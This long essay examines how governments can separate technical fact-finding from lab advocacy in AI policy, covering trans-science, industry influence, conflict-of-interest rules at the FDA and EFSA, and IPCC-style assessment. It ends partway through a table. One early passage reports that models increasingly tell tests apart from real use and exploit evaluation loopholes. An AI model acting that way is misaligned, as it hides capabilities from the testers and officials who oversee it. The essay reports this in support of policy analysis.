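# Separating technical fact-finding from interested advocacy in AI policy advice

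## Why technical advice on AI is hard to separate from the labs' interests

Governments that make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need technical advice on what the newest systems can do, how they fail, and what effects different rules would probably have. Company staff, academics, government institutes, non-profit research groups and international panels all provide it. A handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many of the leading experts, hold most of the evidence about those models, and help pay for outside research. The rules would bind these same labs. Climate science, medicine and aviation have faced versions of this problem and developed procedures to keep facts apart from the interests of whoever supplies them. Governments now use some of these procedures for AI.

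### One question about one model

Suppose a lab has finished training a new model, and a government is considering whether to delay its release. Officials ask whether the model makes serious cyberattacks easier. This technical-sounding question combines several questions that have to be answered in different ways.

| Part of the question | Kind | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people of modest skill break into a set of test networks with the model's help, and how often without it? | Fact | A controlled trial |
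| Have attackers already used the lab's earlier models in real break-ins? | Fact | The lab's usage records, together with victims' investigations |
| How many more attacks will succeed next year if the lab releases the model? | Forecast | Expert estimates now, the record a year later |
| How likely is an attack that blacks out a large region? | Forecast | Expert estimates only, because such events are too rare to count |
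| How much extra risk are the model's benefits worth, and who should have to prove what? | Value judgement | No evidence; somebody has to choose |

The controlled trial is the cleanest of these methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs set up, describes a design for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The same design can be used to test whether a model helps with hacking. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, the participants' skill level and the time they get, and those choices affect the result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before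 release. It also reports that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations, citing security analyses by AI companies.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes how developers decide in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. No trial measures what is intolerable, so setting such a threshold is a decision about other people's risk. When a lab sets the threshold, tests its own model against it and announces that the model stays below it, the announcement combines that decision with a measurement. An official who reads only the announcement can't easily separate the two.

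Fact-finding means establishing what is the case, how sure one can be and what would follow from each option, without saying what should be done. It includes trials, records and forecasts. An assessment is an organised form of fact-finding in which a panel reviews existing research and states its findings and its confidence in them, without recommending policy. Bengio and colleagues' report is an assessment and makes no specific policy recommendations. A recommendation is advice on what a government should do, and it always rests on values as well as facts. "Delay the release by ninety days" is a recommendation even when it comes from a scientist with no stake in the matter. Advocacy is argument that a party with something to gain or lose makes to advance its own position. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an adviser's judgement, whether or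 not it does.

An engineer who owns shares in a lab has a conflict of interest from the day she joins an advisory panel, even if everything she tells the panel is correct. A professor with no stake in the outcome may still get the facts wrong. Knowing an adviser's interests helps a government decide how carefully to check a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

### Where science runs out

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the US nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, called questions like the one about the blackout "trans-scientific". By this he meant questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

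His best-known example concerns radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutation in mice. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters of the time accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%. His other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers traced every chain of component failures they could think of and combined the failure rates, which gave a probability of something like one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody could show that they had thought of every chain. Checking the estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, in which time one would expect about one accident.

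Weinberg gave three reasons why a question may lie beyond science. An answer may be too expensive to get, as with the mice. The subject may vary too much, as when a government wants to know what one person will do. Or the question may be about what is valuable rather than what is true. All three apply to the cyberattack case, since a regional blackout is too rare to measure, attackers are individuals who choose their targets, and the acceptable level of risk is a matter of values. Weinberg wanted scientists to settle the scientific questions by their usual methods, formal hearings with cross-examination to take on the trans-scientific ones, and politics to decide questions of value. He thought scientists' most important duty was "to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins", but admitted that they do it badly. In the dispute over low-level radiation between the critics John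 Gofman and Arthur Tamplin and most nuclear scientists, neither side would quite concede that no answer was available.

A letter to the journal that published the essay, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI because much of what looks unanswerable just can't be answered yet. AI also adds a case that neither text covers. Researchers could measure this month how well a new model helps a novice hacker, but only if they have access to the model. To everyone else, the question looks as unanswerable as the reactor question did.

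Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted Weinberg's assumption that there is a border between science and policy for honest scientists to find. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied the expert committees that advised US regulators, chiefly the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. She argued that advisers and officials negotiate the line case by case, and that the line matters because whatever falls on the science side escapes political challenge. In her account, committees did well when they had room for this negotiation. They produced knowledge that was good enough by scientific standards to support a reasoned decision when time was short and the research was unsettled.

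Value judgments can affect technical findings through the choice of statistical standards. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the standards that researchers applied to good and bad effects of Facebook. Researchers usually judge an effect by its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if there were no real effect. In one internal study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any p-value under 0.1. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter rule that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. In one of these, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. Correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect, although 0.076 would have met the threshold used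 for benefits. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the difference in standards doesn't mean that anyone cheated. But how much proof a harm needs, compared with a benefit, is a policy choice, and here the researchers made it when they chose their statistical methods.

Jasanoff's argument has limits, because some lines are better than others even if people negotiate them, and the mouse experiment needs its billions of animals whoever does the calculation. A practical test is to ask how much each part of an answer would change if someone with the opposite interests had produced it. A success rate in a trial whose rules both sides agreed beforehand would probably change very little. The choice of tasks would change more, and a forecast of next year's attacks more still, because it relies on judgement at every step. The verdict on acceptable risk could reverse. Separating fact from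 interest is therefore a matter of degree. A procedure can increase the part of the answer that would stay the same whoever produced it, and it can stop people from presenting the rest as science.

### Four channels of influence

Even if no one lies, a regulated company can shape advice through the people governments consult, the evidence available to them, the funding for the work, and the choice of advisers.

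Industry produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, so almost everyone who has trained a leading model works for a company or used to. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, writing in *Science* in 2023, found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020 took jobs in industry, up from 21% in 2004. Labs commonly pay staff partly in shares, so financial ties can outlast the job, as can legal ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists in tech companies generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They cite Timnit Gebru, who lost her post at Google after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models (Google described her departure as a resignation). Governments can't easily do without these people, because most countries,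 including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

AI differs most from older cases in access to evidence. An outsider who wants to check a lab's claim needs either the lab's model or the means to build a similar one, which almost nobody has. The UN panel puts the United States at 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China at 15%. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the private sector's share of AI supercomputing power had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

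Outsiders depend on what the labs release, and the labs release less than they did. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the report. The strongest models may not be public. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores for three models that the company had built since August and not released. The newest scored 186.3 on an in-house index that combines many capability tests, compared with 179.4 for the best publicly available Claude model, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An outside scientist who tests the public model carefully and reports the result honestly is therefore describing a weaker model than the lab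 already uses.

Outside reviewers can learn more than the public can, but on the lab's terms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that AI is speeding up research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, an opportunity ordinary readers of the report don't have. Anthropic has also argued, in a text that 53AI reposted, that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI accelerates AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies like itself. That argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the company the main source of evidence on one of the most important questions about its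 own products.

The clearest recent case concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, use 10²⁶ operations to define which models they cover. Outsiders had to guess where the leading models fell. Stanford HAI, in *Research and Development*, treats training compute as something others can estimate independently, unlike the parameter counts (a measure of model size) that frontier labs no longer report. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude.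 According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also acknowledged that labs keep such figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them has a downside.

In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the company's disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware behind them, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. He also noted that "most" of the year's models could have stayed under the threshold while the very largest exceeded it. The company gave no figure for any single model. Outsiders had used public clues and reasonable methods and still overestimated, and they learned this only because the company chose to publish.

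The disclosure could be read as advocacy because it came with a policy position. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish said this might cover more of Anthropic's models than most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A statement against the speaker's apparent interest deserves some extra credit, though outsiders can't verify the efficiency claim either.

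The rest of Kaplan's post is part of a dispute between competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that labs pace themselves by common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is useful for research but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses what the later stages add. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 149 for o3, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. This is a strong argument, but Anthropic used its own version of the index, and it ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Radar Digital adds that METR found OpenAI's loss improving four to ten times faster since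 the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without an equal speed-up in measured capability, and that researchers disagree about why. A government choosing between the two measures would be taking advice from two well-informed rivals, each relying on figures that only its own staff can check.

Labs can also withhold what they find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe asbestos companies that kept quiet about lung disease among their own workers, and Exxon, which kept quiet about the accurate forecasts of global warming it made internally in the late 1970s. Four Meta staff members have alleged to the US Congress that the company hid research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality headsets. Meta says any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. These cases show that companies have the motive and the means to hide findings, but they are not evidence that a frontier lab has hidden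 one of comparable weight. If a lab did, outsiders would find out late.

Industry funding can gradually shift what a field concludes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that, across fields, industry-funded research has tended to favor the funder's interests. Scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and reviewers with soda-industry money were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. A funder doesn't have to tell anyone what to conclude, because it can choose sincere researchers whose views already suit it. Its grants help them publish and win promotion, and over the years the field drifts toward their views. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. Most of their technology examples come from social media, so applying them to frontier AI takes some inference, but computer science has similar funding ties.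 *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding it could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

The AI Index, the source of the figures on industry's share of leading models, also has ties to the labs. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among the Index's supporting partners, alongside the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a steering committee that includes both academic and industry experts. The Index still reported that developers disclose the least about the most capable systems, a finding probably unwelcome to Google and OpenAI. This counts against the idea that funders buy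 results, but it does not settle whether the money affected which questions the survey covers.

A minister who appoints a panel can influence its advice as a funder does through industrial selection, by choosing honest people with known views and then letting them deliberate freely. Sometimes the appointees are the labs' own leaders. In April 2024 the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, named a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board that included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics and civil-rights leaders. International bodies spread the choice more widely. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel for Bengio and colleagues' report, which reduces any one company's influence. This offers less protection where a government wants its own national companies to win, and companies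 in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

The channels also reinforce one another. A government that bars anyone with a financial tie to a lab reduces conflicts of interest among its advisers, but it may become more dependent on the labs for evidence, because the remaining experts know the models only from outside.

### How to tell whether a procedure worked

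In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues identified three qualities that affect whether scientific advice on environment and development gets used. Credibility is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. Salience is relevance to what decision-makers need, when they need it. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was fair, unbiased and respectful of stakeholders' different values. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one of these qualities often lower another.

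Procedures for separating facts from interests can reasonably be judged by whether their findings were accurate, whether opposed parties trusted them, and whether they affected decisions. Accuracy is a tougher standard than credibility, since a finding can satisfy every expert at the time and turn out wrong. It applies to the stated uncertainty as well as the central figure. An outside estimate of training compute would have held up better as a wide range than as a single number. When events are too rare for their frequency to be measured, nobody will ever be able to check the estimate, and the best substitute is the same experts' record, using the same method, on questions whose answers became known.

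Trust in an advisory panel is evidence in its favor only when it comes from opposing sides. Lab executives' trust in a panel that agrees with them is not evidence, and the same is true of the labs' critics. Trust is better evidence when a party keeps accepting a finding that has hurt its interests. Even trust from both sides doesn't guarantee accuracy, because they can agree on a mistake.

An assessment's effect on decisions is the hardest thing to establish, because a minister may cite it in support of something already settled. Judging the effect means comparing the decision with what the government would probably have done without the advice, which usually requires documents or a similar case elsewhere. The effect also depends heavily on timing. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.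 At that rate, the correct figure a year after publication would be three to eight times the published one. More reviewers and more rounds of comment make an assessment more accurate and fairer, but each added month makes it less useful to an official who has to decide now about a model that is ready for release.

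## Declaring, managing and excluding conflicts of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules identify which of a government's advisers stand to gain or lose from a particular answer, and limit their role. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside specialists to vote on questions such as whether to approve a new drug.

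### From declaration to exclusion

Advisers declare their interests, and someone else reviews each declaration and decides what to do about it. At the FDA, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), members fill in a confidential form before each meeting. They list investments, contracts and grants linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child, and any other relationship that might make them look partial. Agency staff then assess the form. Leaving this assessment to the advisers would be unwise, because people tend to underrate their own conflicts. Doctors, for example, rate the influence of drug-company gifts lower than patients do, according to Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*.

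The mildest response to a conflict is disclosure alone, where the adviser takes part as usual and everyone learns of the tie. A waiver also lets the adviser take part, but the agency has to give a reason, usually that it needs this person's knowledge. A recused adviser steps aside from a question but can stay for the others. Exclusion keeps the adviser off the panel. Disclosure relies on listeners to discount the advice by about the right amount, recusal works only if the conflict affects a small part of the agenda, and exclusion works only if there are equally good advisers without conflicts.

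GAO looked at the 17 most recent meetings of the FDA committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting. Its conflict-of-interest reviews led to 15 recusals (about 3% of invitations), one financial waiver and seven authorisations for members whose ties only gave the appearance of a conflict. The FDA publishes its reasons for granting a waiver but not for an authorisation. It also hasn't finalised guidance on how its staff identify a conflict, more than 13 years after a law required it to, so outsiders can't check whether staff treat similar ties alike.

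### Cooling-off periods in European food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risks of pesticides, additives and other products for the European Union, publishes its criteria for conflicts of interest. Under EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025), experts declare all relevant interests from the past five years and report any change within 45 days. One official compares the declaration with a table of criteria, and the legal department checks the result. EFSA counts as a conflict any interest that people could reasonably perceive as compromising an expert's independence, whether or not it actually does.

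Nobody who works for an affected company or owns shares in one can sit on any EFSA panel. For many other ties, EFSA applies a cooling-off period, during which the rules treat a tie that has ended as if it still existed. Someone who has consulted for a private company on a panel's subject, managed it or sat on its scientific advisory board has to wait two years before joining that panel. Former industry employees also wait two years to become members, and five to become chair or vice-chair. Shares have no cooling-off period, so an expert is eligible as soon as they have sold them.

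EFSA treats an expert as conflicted if more than 25% of their research funding on the panel's subject over the previous two years came from private sources. It can grant waivers only for working groups and peer-review meetings, only when it can find no alternative expert, and never to current industry employees or investors. EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year and can ask to see tax returns. An expert who hid a conflict can face penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal with a ban of up to ten years. After a suspension or dismissal, EFSA also reviews the scientific work that the expert contributed to.

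Critics wanted the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to extend its two-year cooling-off period. *We want to get rid of conflict of interests*, published by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, records that EFSA rejected a five-year period because it would roughly double the expertise lost under the two-year rule. The group also complained that experts with industry research funding could still advise EFSA.

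In AI, even a two-year wait could leave an expert's knowledge out of date. At the pace found in the study the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would double at least three times in that period. An engineer who left a frontier lab two years ago may still know a lot about how labs make decisions, but much less about what current models can do. EFSA's rule is also about past jobs, so an academic who hopes to join a lab next year has nothing to declare under it. The FDA's form does cover interests that a member is currently negotiating.

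### How disclosure changed advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can correct for a conflict of interest once they know about it. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design. The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some to estimate the value of six jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. The other students were advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

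In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators in only one of these two groups saw a note under the advice disclosing this. All advisers also privately recorded their own estimate of each jar's value, with a bonus for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, secret | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
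|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates when their conflict was secret, and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than estimators whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was nearly $8 higher. They were less accurate than estimators who did not know about the conflict. They also earned less, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.052).

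Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and that others feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. They examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

The jars were an awkward choice because most people undervalued them, so inflated advice often pushed guesses towards the truth. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, and its members did worse, apparently because their individual guesses varied so much. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, with 261 people, that used four houses in Pittsburgh with an average sale price of about $190,000. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when the incentive was secret, and $255,394 when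 they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

Other researchers have had better results with disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses experiments in which it reduced bias because listeners got feedback, could punish bad advice, or dealt with advisers who followed a norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so a suggestion outside it was plainly false. In one experiment the system punished every liar whom a listener chose to sanction, even if the listener hadn't noticed the lie. Real advisers with conflicts usually believe what they say. Cain is defending his own result here, but the objection fits AI advice well. If a lab scientist says that a model adds little risk of cyberattack, listeners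 could rarely prove that the scientist is lying.

Unlike the students, officials can question their adviser, ask a second one, and take more than ten seconds. The results give reason to doubt disclosure as the only safeguard, but they don't justify ending the collection of declarations for a reviewer who can act on them.

### Votes on drug committees

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting member or consultant disclosed a financial conflict, but only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. They then recounted the votes from 76 meetings on particular drugs, leaving out the people who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug in 31 meetings, more favourable in 8 and stayed the same in 4, while the others had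 no conflicts to remove. The recount never changed whether the overall vote was favourable.

The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure and wanted stricter rules, so this last finding did not help its case. The finding has limits, though. A recount removes a member's vote but not what the member said in the earlier discussion. Only 11 meetings could be used to test whether individuals with ties to the drug's own maker voted differently. By contrast, at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the period studied, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, against 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

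In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company that makes the drug, had odds of voting for the drug 1.49 times those of members with no ties, which would raise an even chance of a yes vote to about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 83%. She found no significant difference for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that members with an ownership interest only in the sponsor also had higher odds of voting favourably.

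These are associations, and they may arise because a company invites people onto its advisory board who already like its drug. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same selection effect in research funding. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite relation under a broader one. Together, the studies suggest a modest bias on average and a larger one among people closely tied to a single company.

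Most lab staff who own shares hold them in their own employer. If a panel has to decide whether one lab may release one model, a shareholder in that lab resembles a committee member tied only to the sponsor. An adviser with money from several rival labs would gain less from favouring any one of them. But many AI questions concern a rule for the whole industry, such as a licence that every frontier lab would need. On those questions, owning shares in several labs increases an adviser's total stake in the outcome. A shareholder in one lab might even favour a strict rule if it would hurt competitors more, so a financial interest is not always a reason to want less regulation.

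### What exclusion costs

In 2007 the US Congress barred FDA advisers from meetings that could affect their finances and capped the number of waivers to this rule. Cooper and Riskind found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply. Votes for approval also rose, an unintended effect.

Consultants working for the FDA had warned that excluding members with conflicts could mean losing knowledge. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Those who had needed waivers averaged 0.40 on a combined index, and the rest 0.31. They then identified 70 candidates with enough expertise to replace 17 members with waivers, but many of the candidates would probably have needed waivers too. The consultants didn't contact any of the 70.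 Their client relied on waivers, and its recruiting methods may have caused some of the difficulty. GAO reported around the same time that the FDA and industry wanted the same leading experts, but also that the FDA depended on word of mouth and could have searched more widely. At 7 of the 16 committees in Lurie and colleagues' sample, no more than 20% of appearances involved a conflict.

Exclusion rules can also affect which experts a committee loses. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred people who held EPA grants from its advisory committees, arguing that they could not be independent of an agency that funded them. The policy removed university scientists, who apply for such grants, but not scientists employed by the companies that the EPA regulates. Two federal courts ruled against it in 2020 because the agency had not adequately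 explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that grant holders could serve. EFSA's rules, by contrast, generally don't treat research or teaching for a public institution as a conflict.

A government close to the AI industry could copy Pruitt's rule by barring academics who hold grants from its own AI safety institute. Strict conflict rules can also become a pretext for replacing a whole panel, as when the US health secretary cited conflicts of interest in dismissing the government's vaccine advisers in 2025.

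### Applying the rules to AI experts

The EU's and the UN's scientific panels on AI already require members to declare interests. How a declared interest should be handled depends on what kind it is.

Current lab employees are the clearest case for exclusion from membership. Disclosure adds nothing, because everyone already knows where they work, and the coin-jar results suggest that listeners probably wouldn't correct for it properly. Recusal would keep them out of most of the agenda, since nearly every question about frontier AI affects their employer or a rival. The panel could still hear what they know in some non-voting way.

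Former staff who still hold shares look independent, but their conflict is harder to manage. Under EFSA's rules an expert can end such a conflict by selling, but staff of a private company often can't sell when they like, because the company decides when and to whom. The company may also be able to use the shares to put pressure on them. After an outcry in 2024, OpenAI dropped exit terms that threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity unless they promised not to criticise it. At the time of Lurie and colleagues' study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. One five-millionth of a lab valued at $500 billion is worth that much. Disclosure is too weak a safeguard for a holding of this size. A panel could reasonably exclude these people until they have sold, and offer recusal only where the holding is small and the question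 concerns a different company.

Technology-company funding was so common in the Grey Hoodie study that academics with lab money are probably too numerous to exclude. EFSA's 25% threshold for private funding is a workable alternative if it covers more than cash. Suppose a professor has €200,000 in public grants and €100,000 worth of free computing time from a lab. The private share is a third, which is over the limit, if the panel counts the computing time, and zero if it doesn't. Early access to unreleased models is harder to value, and a lab can withdraw it from a researcher whose results it dislikes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the norms for reporting industry funding in technology research as lenient, so routine disclosures won't reveal much of this. A panel would have to ask the professor directly, then recuse them from questions about the donor lab.

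Some researchers' only tie to a lab is through their funder. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's main funding round in 2021, is also a major donor to AI safety research. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), invested in the same round. A researcher on one of their grants owns no shares and may not know what the funder owns. The FDA has a similar problem with the patient and consumer representatives on its committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a representative active in an advocacy group that received drug-company money. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor itself. Representatives often didn't mention these groups at the meetings, and the section of the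 FDA's form that covers such ties, "Other Involvements", makes up about 2% of the form.

Excluding everyone with this sort of funding would remove much of the field that studies the most severe AI risks. It's unclear which way the donors' interests would bias advice, since they fund a lot of work that calls for tighter rules on labs, including Anthropic. Disclosure works better for this group than for the others, as long as the panel traces the money one step back and asks funders what they own. Recusal makes sense when the question concerns a company in which the funder has a stake.

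Evaluators who test models for a fee have a similar dependence on the companies they judge. For auditors of frontier labs, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period before an auditor can join a lab or a lab employee can join an audit firm. Advisory panels could adopt the same cooling-off rule, which would cover academics hoping for a lab job. It would also deter some of the best candidates, who would be giving up a much higher salary.

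### Interests that aren't financial

Conflicts of interest can be reputational as well as financial. A researcher who has told the public that AI may cause human extinction, or that such warnings are marketing, has a reputation at stake. The working paper behind Cooper and Riskind's article, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found little significant evidence that FDA advisers voted with their financial interests, but stronger evidence that expertise and links to advocacy groups influenced votes in one direction or the other.

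Recusal and exclusion work badly when the conflict comes from a person's reputation or public views. People can't sell a reputation as they can sell shares, and most people who know enough about AI risk to advise usefully have already said something about it in public. EFSA (2024) does apply the same bar to NGO employees as to industry staff, and a panel on AI could apply that to paid campaigners on either side. For everyone else, disclosure is less of a problem than it was in the coin-jar experiment, because listeners can read a published view and at least see which way it leans.

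EFSA's ban on reviewing one's own work is probably the most useful rule to borrow. A researcher who designed a well-known test of hacking ability could sit on a panel about cyber risk, but would leave the room when the panel judged how much that test can prove. So would a critic whose best-known paper attacks the test.

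## Assessment without recommendation: how the IPCC model works

A government can use conflict-of-interest rules to limit who advises it, and it can also ask for an assessment, which limits what the advisers deliver. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known body that produces assessments, but the standard argument for separating findings from policy comes from an earlier US dispute over chemicals.

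### The Red Book

Around 1980, critics were attacking US regulators' decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, asbestos and other substances, and Congress ordered a study of how to make the underlying science more reliable and objective. The study's 14 authors included university scientists, a law professor, an official of the car workers' union and an employee of the chemical company American Cyanamid. The National Research Council published the study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book.

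The committee divided a regulator's work into risk assessment and risk management. In risk assessment, scientists work out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and therefore how many people it is likely to harm. Risk management is deciding what to do, which also depends on cost, law and public values.

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended that agencies keep risk assessment distinct from risk management in their thinking and their documents. It did not recommend a separate organisation for assessment, which an industry coalition had proposed. The committee recognised that assessment itself involves policy choices. Scientists who have tested a chemical on rats at high doses must pick a curve to estimate its effect on people at low doses, and no affordable experiment will tell them which curve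 is right. The committee advised agencies to settle such choices in advance, in written guidelines, which makes it harder to pick a curve that suits a particular decision. Frank Press, the National Research Council's chairman, wrote in his covering letter that the basic problem was "the incompleteness of data", which no reorganisation would fix. The EPA adopted the report's principles and has kept them.

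### Who can change what in an IPCC report

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and its members are governments. Volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three groups, covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions). An IPCC report can state how far emissions would have to fall to meet a given temperature limit, but not which limit governments should choose. The IPCC (2013) set out who controls each step of an assessment.

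| Step | Who decides | What governments can change |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | All member governments, using an outline that experts drafted | Whether to have a report, its topics, timetable and budget |
| Choice of authors | The working group's bureau, whose members governments elect | They nominate candidates but don't make the final choice |
| Drafting | The authors | Nothing |
| Review | The authors, while review editors check that they considered every substantive comment | They can comment, as outside experts can |
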